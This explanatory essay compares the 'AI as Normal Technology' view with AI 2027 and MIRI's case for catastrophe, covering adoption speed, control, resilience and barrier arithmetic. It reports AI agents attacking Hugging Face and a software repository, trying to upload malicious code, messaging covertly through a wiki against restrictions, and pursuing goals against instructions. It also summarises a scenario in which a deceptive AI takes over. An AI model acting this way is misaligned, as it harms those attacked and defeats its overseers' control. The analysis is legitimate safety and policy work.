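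A capable model may also be too unreliable to sell. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, partly because developers had to learn about rare situations on real roads and could put only as many cars there as safety allowed. Narayanan expects AI in general to develop in a similar way. He thinks developers have largely exhausted what a model can learn from the internet, so further progress will depend on experience that systems gain in use. If he is right, slow adoption will also slow innovation by limiting that experience.

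Organisations then have to change. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they gave machines their own motors, rearranged the building to suit the flow of work and retrained their staff. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this took about 40 years.

Safety rules further delay the adoption of AI where mistakes can kill or ruin someone. In their 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, including to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation would constrain doctors who wanted to hand over their decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think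 that many such limits should exist, but they do not defend every delay. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, at enormous cost.

Radiology is the best-known example used to argue that AI is a normal technology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Ten years later, radiologists' employment and wages were still rising, according to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than the tasks it contains, and he does not attribute the growth to some task at which radiologists still beat the software. However, radiology is a heavily licensed profession, so it is weaker evidence about work such as programming, which anyone may do and whose results are often easy to check.

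### Control without a technical breakthrough

Narayanan and Kapoor defend their optimism about safety on separate grounds, chiefly that people can withhold power from a system however intelligent it becomes. They also think greater intelligence is less useful than many people suppose. Narayanan sorts tasks by what limits human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so a fast machine wins easily. He thinks most work is unlike chess. In medical research, for example, the limit is missing knowledge, which someone has to obtain through experiments and trials.

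Narayanan and Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that human evolution on the savannah did not select for the best possible forecasters, so there is no reason to think that people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of their tools, not their biology, and that a trained team with good tools can already forecast nearly as well as the available data allow. Their prediction may not hold for long, since the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates that language models will match the best human forecasters around mid-2027. A tie would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, but it would make their confidence about an upper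 limit harder to defend.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the debate about controlling AI has concentrated too much on two extremes. One is to align the model and leave safety decisions to it. This fails against misuse because the model lacks context. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether a marketer or a fraudster sends it. The other is to have a person approve every action, which is so slow that the person either stops reading or loses business to a less careful competitor.

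Engineers already use methods that fall between these to control other dangerous or unreliable systems. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay mentions auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it behaves abnormally. Under the rule of least privilege, a system receives only the access its task requires. Formal verification proves mathematically that software meets its specification. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their working lives specifying what AI systems should do and controlling them. In 2025 they wrote that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They also expected companies to want control, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business.

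### Why they prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They recommend policies that would help whether or not the danger is real, above all those that build resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their examples include better email filters against fraud and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. They also include a free press and fair labour markets, because these protect democracy against many kinds of shock.

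The main alternative is nonproliferation, keeping the most powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted developers. Narayanan and Kapoor object that governments would need a great deal of central power to enforce this, and that the few developers would become single points of failure. If someone stole or independently built a powerful model, the rest of society would face it suddenly, with little experience of defending against it. They also argue that if AI is a normal technology, its most likely harms are the familiar ones of industrial capitalism, such as inequality, and that concentrating power would make these harms worse.

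The case for resilience over restriction is a good one for harms that arrive gradually and leave the victims able to respond, such as fraud. Those who fear a misaligned superintelligence think it would leave nobody to learn from the first failure. They could also accept that nonproliferation is brittle and still prefer it to no barrier at all. Narayanan and Kapoor offer resilience as a way to act sensibly without knowing how likely such a catastrophe is, but the case for it does depend on that likelihood.

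### What they changed after the Hugging Face incident

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in September 2026 with a 13,000-word essay on loss of control. By then the public knew that, besides attacking Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to exchange messages despite restrictions, and had attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code to it. Kapoor and Narayanan took a position between the security practitioners who blamed OpenAI's carelessness and the AI safety researchers who blamed its models.

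They agree with the security practitioners that the breach happened because OpenAI had not protected itself adequately, and that known methods would have prevented it. But they reject the idea that AI companies merely need to catch up with thirty-year-old security practice. They now say that controlling agents is a research problem of its own, and that the methods will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in them. They are "cautiously optimistic" that this can work.

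Proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology agree with safety researchers that new technical and policy measures are urgent. They reject the assumption that the endless list of things a rogue agent might do makes it catastrophic in itself, and prefer to identify particular dangers and defend against each. Their first priority is cyberattacks, because an agent can carry one out from beginning to end without human help. They also want defences against biological weapons and the risks of military AI. They think it plausible, though not certain, that agents will give attackers an advantage over defenders, and consider the evidence strong enough to start helping defenders now.

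Kapoor and Narayanan's recommendations are largely institutional. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and policymakers to make this clear. They also want funding for research on controlling more capable agents, and for turning existing research into tools that engineers can easily use. They argue that companies must also change how they are run, because even good tools don't help if teams under deadline never install them. They want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, partly to slow the companies down. They proposed this in response to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who had called that month for the industry to "pace the frontier".

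They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, so they underestimated how fast it could improve in a single field such as hacking.

The admission about testing affects their central argument. In 2025 they held that risks arise when people deploy AI, so they worried less about how fast its capabilities grow. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the hacking, so the customers, regulators and procurement officers who are supposed to slow a product's adoption had no chance to intervene. The commercial argument for control is also weaker inside a laboratory. Customers may abandon an unreliable product, but a badly isolated test does its developer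 no harm until something escapes.

Kapoor and Narayanan see the same events as support for what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents' conduct became public when they were far from doing serious damage and bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. This is a reasonable reading of the July events, but it can't establish how often such behaviour will come to light in future, because any incident that agents had concealed well would be missing from the record. Cotra fears that later agents will conceal their behaviour in this way.

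By November the emphasis had moved further towards reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study how fast AI spreads, what holds it back and whether it might come to improve itself. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But they say existing institutions provide stability and also need "serious reforms", and they call resilience the most neglected defence. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had said that keeping control of AI would not require drastic policy interventions, by which they meant emergency restrictions on AI development. The two positions are therefore compatible, but governments would have to do considerably more under the later one.

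### The AI 2027 scenario

Two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology* appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo (formerly of OpenAI), Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story about the next few years. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems mainly to speed up its own research. Each system helps to build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement. During 2027 the systems take over programming and then most of the research, and the company's scientists struggle to follow what the systems are doing.

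Researchers at OpenBrain then find evidence that their best system is deceiving them. A small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using it, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, and the system designs a successor that serves its own ends, wins the trust of governments and armies, and eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and rebuild the system more safely, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

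Institutions such as Congress and the courts remain in place throughout the story, but they are too slow. The important decisions happen inside one company in less time than it takes to pass a bill. The public sees only weaker models, months late, and the government relies on the company for information and later on the AI systems for advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are largely outside the AI. An AI with a better design would still need data from the real world and regulators' approval. In a footnote, however, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Some people in the industry expect that soon. Thompson notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave it a 60% chance of happening by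 2028.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, object to the whole genre. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Social Technology*, traces it to the science fiction of the 1990s, particularly Vernor Vinge's "Singularity", the moment when machines outgrow humans and everything changes. Farrell and Shalizi think it is a category error to regard large language models as developing into agents with their own aims. They see a language model as a link between its user and the many people who wrote its training text, even though the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. They therefore class AI with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which also reorganise how people relate to one another. In their view, the real Singularity was the Industrial Revolution, which has been unfolding messily for two centuries and has AI as its latest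 stage. They think scholars can study the consequences as they happen but cannot predict them.

The comparison with bureaucracy raises useful questions, such as who gains influence when an office replaces its clerks with a model trained by a private company. It is less effective as a reply to *AI 2027*, because an idea that comes from science fiction may still be right. Farrell and Shalizi also describe language models as producing text that loosely approximates human reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with later events. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the main open problems in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). And however they are classified, the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued a goal for days against their instructions.

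### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025 members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* team published the result in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The statement relies on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply.

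The *AI 2027* team, like Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI will be a normal technology, or close to it, until strong AGI exists, and that the result will not be normal at all if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They disagree mainly about whether that can happen. The *AI 2027* team thinks it more likely than not. Its members' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035, somewhat later than their estimates when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build such a system solely in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the outside world.

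The two teams expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Both teams also predicted that in early 2029 most people would still have jobs, the world would look much the same, and AI would not be discovering new science independently. That last prediction already looks wrong for mathematics, more than two years before that date.

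Narayanan and Kapoor agree with *AI 2027* on more policies than the two sides' reputations suggest. Both would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems from controlling data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. Both want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow the industry. They also agree that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous. They still disagree about control. *AI 2027* holds that methods such as monitoring will work on weaker systems but fail as AI becomes superhuman, leaving only alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep relying on a mixture of defences.

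In light of Asterisk's statement, ordinary economic figures do little to decide between the two teams, because both had predicted an ordinary economy at this stage. Thompson points out that in May 2026 American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. People often cite such figures in favour of the normal-technology view.

### Could AI do the adopting itself?

Critics of the slow-diffusion argument think it treats AI as a tool that people must change their work to accommodate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, attributes the main reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher: a sufficiently capable system could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to its own use. A company that buys software has to redesign its procedures and train its staff, but it has much less to do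 when it hires a good remote worker, who reads the manuals and asks colleagues how things are done. Tom Davidson's model of AI development adds a feedback effect, in which even partial automation of mental work speeds up later automation.

The review also gives the opposing case, that regulatory approval, legal liability and the need for physical infrastructure will delay adoption however capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly, adding that AI is entering an economy that earlier technologies have already made efficient, so the steps it speeds up are often not the ones causing the delay. In law, faster drafting may only lead both sides to file more. They also note that OpenAI sends engineers to work with John Deere and individual farmers on applying pesticides. They take this as a sign that AI companies have started to accept that good models do not spread by themselves.

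The critics are more convincing about some obstacles than others. An AI system that learns as a good employee does would require less of the training and reorganisation that did much to slow electrification, but it would still need permission to prescribe drugs. Competition might weaken that obstacle over time if new companies designed around AI take business from older ones and press for different rules, but the pace of change would still depend on legislatures and courts.

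In *AI 2027*, self-improvement requires rapid adoption of AI at only one AI company, not in hospitals or on farms. The company's staff are enthusiastic, their work is mostly digital, and their research needs few permits. Slow diffusion everywhere else would delay the benefits to the public without necessarily delaying the danger. To answer this objection, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their claim that progress inside the laboratory depends on feedback from outside it.

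Another complaint is about the word "normal". The forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* argues that the broad automation of human occupations, which Narayanan himself foresees, would be highly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They chose "normal" to distinguish their view from the belief that AI is an exception to everything known about technology.

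### Evidence on the speed of change

The most familiar argument for rapid adoption is a chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the chart counted only curious early users, and that the total had merely doubled a year later. Growth since then has been much stronger than that doubling suggests. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI gave a total of 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

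Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI reaches people quickly, as these numbers show. Their slogan is that deployment is not diffusion, and they ask how long people use AI and for what. Their figures on this supported them, at least at first. Narayanan's slides cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose its slower "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release. Those figures are now old, and a billion users could be using AI mostly for shallow tasks or doing a fair amount of serious work with it.

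Revenue is better evidence, because it measures use that somebody considers worth paying for. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Expert forecasters with strong records had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. This counts against the claim that adoption is slow. But the sum is only about a tenth of one per cent of the world economy, and it includes sales to technology companies that were always going to adopt AI first.

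Todd's results on capability are more dramatic but matter less to this dispute. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that a breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, since they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Their position is consistent, but it also means no benchmark result can support it.

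Economists have grown less sure that the effects will be slow. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they expected more disruption to work than most economists did. On July 13, 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers that included sixteen Nobel laureates released Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. This is expert opinion about what could happen, but it comes from the profession whose studies of electrification supplied the case for slow change.

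Anthropic's use of its own model, Claude, bears on the central claim of *AI 2027*, that AI will automate AI research. Infobae reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

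In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the AI field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months makes that judgement look badly dated, but it does not settle whether self-improvement will run away. Anthropic's models have not improved 45 times as fast despite 45 times as much code. Both teams had predicted this, because when AI takes over part of the research, the parts left to humans slow down the rest. The important question now is how long humans will keep doing those parts.

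Epoch AI, a research group, tested this on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). On every task, all six recent models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. That gap is good evidence for what Narayanan and Kapoor say about benchmarks. The models' weak judgement also fits their view that the remaining work will be harder to automate, but Fable's average of over 80% suggests that much of it is already within reach.

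Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts bear on a different claim, that one can predict AI's social effects from its technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the technical predictions in his 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has acknowledged. For instance, the essay predicted that AI propaganda would play a much larger part in politics than it has so far.

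This record is a reason to take the technical timeline of *AI 2027* seriously and to doubt its account of how committees, governments and the public would behave. It is equally a reason to doubt anyone confident that institutions will cope. Narayanan and Kapoor make few predictions about how institutions will behave, and they recommend resilience because they expect to be surprised. They did predict that companies would take basic precautions with their AI systems.

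## Does the argument for AI catastrophe depend on claims about society?

Narayanan and Kapoor misjudged how carefully AI companies would behave, and had to revise part of their case. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks his own, much darker forecast does not need detailed assumptions of that kind. In April 2023 he listed ten reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to ruin humanity's future. Two readers, Dustin Moskovitz and Stefan Schubert, objected that the outcome would depend heavily on how people responded to the danger, which Bensinger had hardly discussed. Bensinger (2023) replied at length in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*.

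### Ten reasons for expecting ruin

Bensinger expects AI that can do science as well as people to overtake human scientists almost at once, because evolution never selected human brains for science, and engineers can keep adding computing power to a machine. He thinks that carrying out a plan chosen at random from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal would very probably kill everyone, because most such plans work better if they also gather resources and remove anyone who might interfere. People's plans are rarely like this, because human brains share a lot of inherited machinery that shapes them. In his view, present training methods do not give an AI that machinery, and neither would raising it like a child.

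He thought in 2023 that this kind of AI could well be 5 or 15 years away, while researchers did not know how to align it and had learned little about how to in the previous ten years. New and complicated software usually fails in ways its makers did not expect. Developers can reward behaviour that looks right, but they cannot directly build in the goals they want or see clearly what training has produced. They also lack tools that a safe project would seem to need, such as a way to look inside an AI and confirm that it is thinking only about the room it is meant to work in.

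Only one of the ten reasons was about society: neither AI researchers nor the wider world was taking the problem seriously. That reason is now the most outdated, since by September 2026 the head of Anthropic was calling for the industry to slow down.

But a count of nine to one overstates the separation. Bensinger's point about software includes a claim about competition, that safety is harder to achieve when a careful team has to outpace many careless rivals. How soon such AI arrives also depends on how much investors put into it.

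### The objections and Bensinger's reply

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a major funder of AI safety research, wrote that MIRI's argument seemed "almost more about sociology than computer science/security". As he understood it, MIRI assumed that people would react too late, refuse to give up benefits to reduce a risk, and fail to coordinate, and that governments would be feckless. He thought this was a large part of why MIRI seemed overconfident to people, since few believe that anyone can predict society so well.

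Schubert, a philosopher, called the list well written but distinguished warnings from predictions. A warning can concentrate on the technology, because its purpose is to make people respond. Someone who wants to predict what will actually happen has to estimate the response as well. Schubert thought Bensinger had given good reasons to take the risk seriously, but weaker reasons to expect ruin. He later suggested that Bensinger should answer an argument that many people would make:

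1. Whether AI causes doom depends on how society responds.
2. How society will respond is uncertain.
3. So doom is uncertain, and its probability is not very high.

Bensinger replied that he makes only weak claims about society, which people can accept without an elaborate theory of politics. One is that if fifty large AI companies could all use a dangerous AI, at least one of them would. Another is that humanity does not reliably increase its efforts in proportion to how important, difficult and strange a problem is. A civilisation that did, he notes, would have started on this problem early and left itself a wide margin for error. He put the technical claims first because evidence that few people work on alignment will not worry a reader who thinks alignment is easy.

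He quoted an earlier conversation in which Yudkowsky had declined to forecast politics in detail. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how he thought governments would respond to AI, Yudkowsky answered, "Why would I be expected to know that?" He was willing only to doubt that they would respond much better than they ever had before. Deep cooperation between the United States and China before an AI disaster, for instance, sounded to him like "something that has never happened". Bensinger calls such statements anti-predictions, meaning that they reject one unusually good outcome without choosing among the many others.

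Bensinger's forecast also allows for some government action. He was unsure whether people would panic and ban some AI work. He guessed that a panic might gain five years, or twenty with amazing luck, but he would still expect catastrophe if superintelligence arrived in 2055 instead of 2035. People would still have to align it and solve what he calls the deployment problem, which is how to use powerful AI, or stop others from using it, so that no reckless developer destroys the world.

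On the three-step argument, Bensinger agreed that uncertainty about society was one of his largest reasons for hope. Uncertainty about the technical problem was perhaps a larger one, because we have a great deal of evidence about how nations behave, but no amount of failed research can rule out a brilliant new idea. But he thought that either a social or a technical solution would take something close to a miracle. In his view, one can be fairly confident that civilisation will not do something far harder than anything it has done before, even without knowing how it will fail.

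The three-step argument fails as it stands. A forecaster can be uncertain about an event and still give it a 90% chance. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to extinction risk written mainly by Bensinger, compares the mistake to thinking you have a 50% chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose. A better version would start from the probability of an adequate response. Anyone who puts that at 40% cannot consistently put the chance of doom above 60%.

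### What the numbers say

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, presents a model that readers can use to test both sides with arithmetic. It describes four barriers between humanity and destruction by AI. Extremely powerful AI may prove scientifically too hard to build. Humanity may ban the research. Powerful AI may have goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity (alignment). Or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason (oversight). In the model, humanity survives the next few thousand years if any one barrier holds. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

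The probability of destruction is the chance that the first barrier fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of the four barriers has a 90% chance of failing, the result is about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%. An optimist who gives each a 10% chance gets one in ten thousand. Moderate disagreements about each barrier therefore lead to very large differences in the total.

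The ban is the most obviously social of the four barriers. The table varies its chance of success and leaves the other three alone.

| Chance that each of the other three barriers fails | Ban has no chance | Ban has a 10% chance | Ban has a 50% chance | Ban has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 66% | 36% | 7% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 11% | 6% | 1% |

Bensinger's reply to the three-step argument is sound here. Someone who is pessimistic about the other barriers and can't say whether a ban has a 10% or a 50% chance would still put the probability of doom between 36% and 66%. To get below 5%, they would need to be about 93% confident in a ban.

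But the same row supports Moskovitz and Schubert. The prospects of a ban can move the estimate by more than 60 percentage points for a person who is gloomy about the technology, compared with about 12 for a person with even odds on everything else. The people most pessimistic about the technology therefore have the most reason to care about politics. In *The Problem*, MIRI reports that its research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response. In the model, that means each of the other three barriers has at least about a 96% chance of failing, and even then an even chance of a ban would halve the danger.

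Bensinger says that a twenty-year delay would not strongly change the outlook. Cappelen and colleagues count a ban as successful only if it protects humanity for thousands of years, so a twenty-year ban can help only by improving the other barriers. If twenty extra years of research raised alignment's chance of success from 10% to 50%, the gloomy estimate would fall from 66% to 36%, the same drop as if a lasting ban had become that much more likely. If the research achieved nothing, the estimate would stay at 66%. Bensinger's claim is therefore about how slowly alignment research will progress, which depends partly on how many good researchers society pays to do it.

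### What if the barriers fail together?

This arithmetic does not assume that the barriers are independent, because Cappelen and colleagues estimate how likely each barrier is to fail given that the earlier ones have already failed. It would be a mistake to judge each barrier separately and then multiply.

Suppose each of the four barriers has a 50% chance of failing. If they are independent, all four fail about 6% of the time. If a single cause determines whether they all fail or all hold, the figure is 50%. The relationship between the barriers makes less difference to the estimate of a pessimist who gives each one a 10% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is then between 10%, if they always succeed together, and 40%, if no two ever do, so the probability of doom is between 60% and 90%. People with moderate views therefore have much more reason than pessimists to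 ask what the barriers have in common.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether technical alignment methods would fail together. Ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail one time in ten billion if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that pretends to be aligned during training. The cheap methods, which fit easily into the way companies already train their models, share almost all of their weaknesses. The methods with the fewest weaknesses are expensive or produce less capable systems. The comparison is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory.

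Dung and Mai call the cost of making a system safe a "safety tax", and they doubt that private companies afraid of falling behind will pay a high one. Unwillingness to bear costs is therefore a plausible common cause of failure. If the world has refused to ban dangerous research, governments and companies will probably also refuse to pay for slow, expensive alignment methods or thorough monitoring. If the failure of a ban lowered the chances of successful alignment and oversight from 50% to 30% each, the moderate estimate of doom would roughly double, from 6% to 12%. But a ban might also fail because AI had turned out to be easy to align, in which case the later barriers would be stronger than they looked.

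Some barriers may work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a more powerful system evades the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that safety advocates should prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

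### Is "society will not do enough" a weak claim?

Bensinger's example of the fifty companies seems plausible. If each company independently had a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 92%. With three companies, it is 14%. The claim is easy to accept because the number of companies is large, and that number depends on export controls, security against theft, and whether developers publish their models. Moskovitz made a similar point, replying that the deployment problem is "part of societal response to me, not separate".

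Bensinger granted some of this. He wrote that two people who disagree about how readily Larry Page or Mark Zuckerberg would endanger the world might also disagree about whether a responsible project would have eight months or twelve to act. He also agreed that the difficulty of alignment arguably depends on society, because what people need an aligned AI to do depends on what everyone else would do with the technology. He holds that the argument for catastrophe needs both social and technical claims, but that the social ones are easy to accept while the technical ones are contentious.

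*The Problem* relies on more social claims than this suggests. MIRI argues there that AI companies are not seriously trying to align superintelligence, and notes that OpenAI set up a team to do so but disbanded it after only ten months. MIRI also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would succeed, and calls this "an organizational and bureaucratic problem, and not just a technical one". It argues that too few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and that many researchers have strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own work. These criticisms are plausible, but they are about institutions, and they help explain why MIRI expects alignment to fail. Moskovitz was right to that extent, although better institutions would still face a technical problem that MIRI considers extremely hard.

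Bensinger also argues that "adequate strategies are conjunctive", meaning that many things must go right at once. This is compatible with *AI Survival Stories*, even though any one of its barriers is enough for humanity to survive, because a single barrier can require several things to go right. According to Cappelen and colleagues, a ban requires decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, to conclude that the danger outweighs the benefits, and to coordinate with their rivals. If each step has a 50% chance once the previous steps have succeeded, the ban has a one-in-eight chance.

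Company plans have the same weakness. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions on which Google's 2025 safety plan depends. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. But such calculations are easy to abuse, because anyone can make a plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps. Bensinger concedes that rocket launches need many things to go right and usually succeed. Engineers test rocket parts and learn from explosions, and the real disagreement is over whether people will be able to learn from failures with superintelligence.

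Yudkowsky has also made at least one strong political forecast. In 2021 he wrote that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would begin to gain significant time, and that governments would not come close to that level before the world ended. He may be right, but this is a confident prediction about how governments will behave under a threat they have never faced.

### How much would society have to do?

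The more society has to do to avoid catastrophe, the less a prediction of failure depends on bold claims about politics. If survival requires every major power to give up a valuable technology for decades, pessimism is easy to defend. If it requires companies to isolate their tests and limit what agents can access, as Kapoor and Narayanan largely believe, then predicting failure is a bold claim about society. OpenAI's lapses before the July 2026 breach give that claim some support, though the company tightened its controls afterwards.

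Yudkowsky has lowered his estimate of the effort needed. He was partly persuaded by the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that the most advanced chips all come from one supply chain, which depends on a single maker of the machines that print them. He allowed that controlling those chips might therefore take cooperation on the scale of the First World War instead of the Second. That would still be an enormous effort, but his revision shows that even within MIRI the estimate can change in response to ordinary facts about industry.

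The historical evidence on what societies will give up is mixed. Cappelen and colleagues mention the abolition of chattel slavery, the taboo on human cloning and the treaties against chemical weapons. They also point out that Three Mile Island significantly affected the construction of nuclear reactors, although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them. None of the examples of learning from accidents has held back a technology for anything like a thousand years. AI developers also have the incentive Krueger described to take the benefits themselves while everyone shares the risk.

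Only certain kinds of accident could change this. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if a small adjustment would not have prevented it. People will always be tempted to blame human error or to look for a feature they can fix. Human error was a large part of the cause of the Hugging Face breach, so the breach may be a weak argument for a ban.

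### How MIRI came to propose an international halt

MIRI spent most of its history on technical research. In January 2024 its new chief executive announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI (2024) considered it "very unlikely" that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent extinction, but saw that the release of ChatGPT had made many more people willing to discuss the danger. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter*, summarised the reasoning as growing pessimism about alignment and relatively more hope about policy. By May, MIRI aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, wrote that "nothing less than this" would prevent disaster.

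Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a wide audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a conditional claim, so it can be true whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. They think it holds for any builder, whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. MIRI's figure of more than 90% is also conditional, because it assumes no aggressive policy response. Both fit Schubert's description of a warning. Bensinger's 2023 list, by contrast, was a forecast that ruin would come, so it required an estimate of what people would do.

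*The Problem* describes the first step as an "off switch" for frontier AI. Governments would identify the organisations involved, track the specialised hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order a shutdown. MIRI hopes this will appeal to people who do not share its fears, because the same arrangements could contain smaller mishaps. It wants governments to act soon, since a shutdown becomes more costly as the economy comes to depend on AI.

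*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out what a treaty might contain. It would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research, while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues judge that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, though advances in AI could make it less effective. They also say that the political will does not yet exist. What governments did in 2026 fell far short of such a treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms as a precedent. START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, whereas MIRI wrote in 2025 that AI more capable than any human might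 be only a year or two away.

A technical problem can call for a political remedy, just as doctors who cannot cure a disease may recommend quarantine. MIRI can also campaign for a ban without thinking one likely. In the gloomy version of the model, raising the chance of a lasting ban from 10% to 20% lowers the probability of doom by about seven percentage points, and so does an equal increase in the chance of solving alignment. It therefore makes sense to work on whichever barrier extra effort can strengthen more, and by 2024 MIRI had decided that this was policy.

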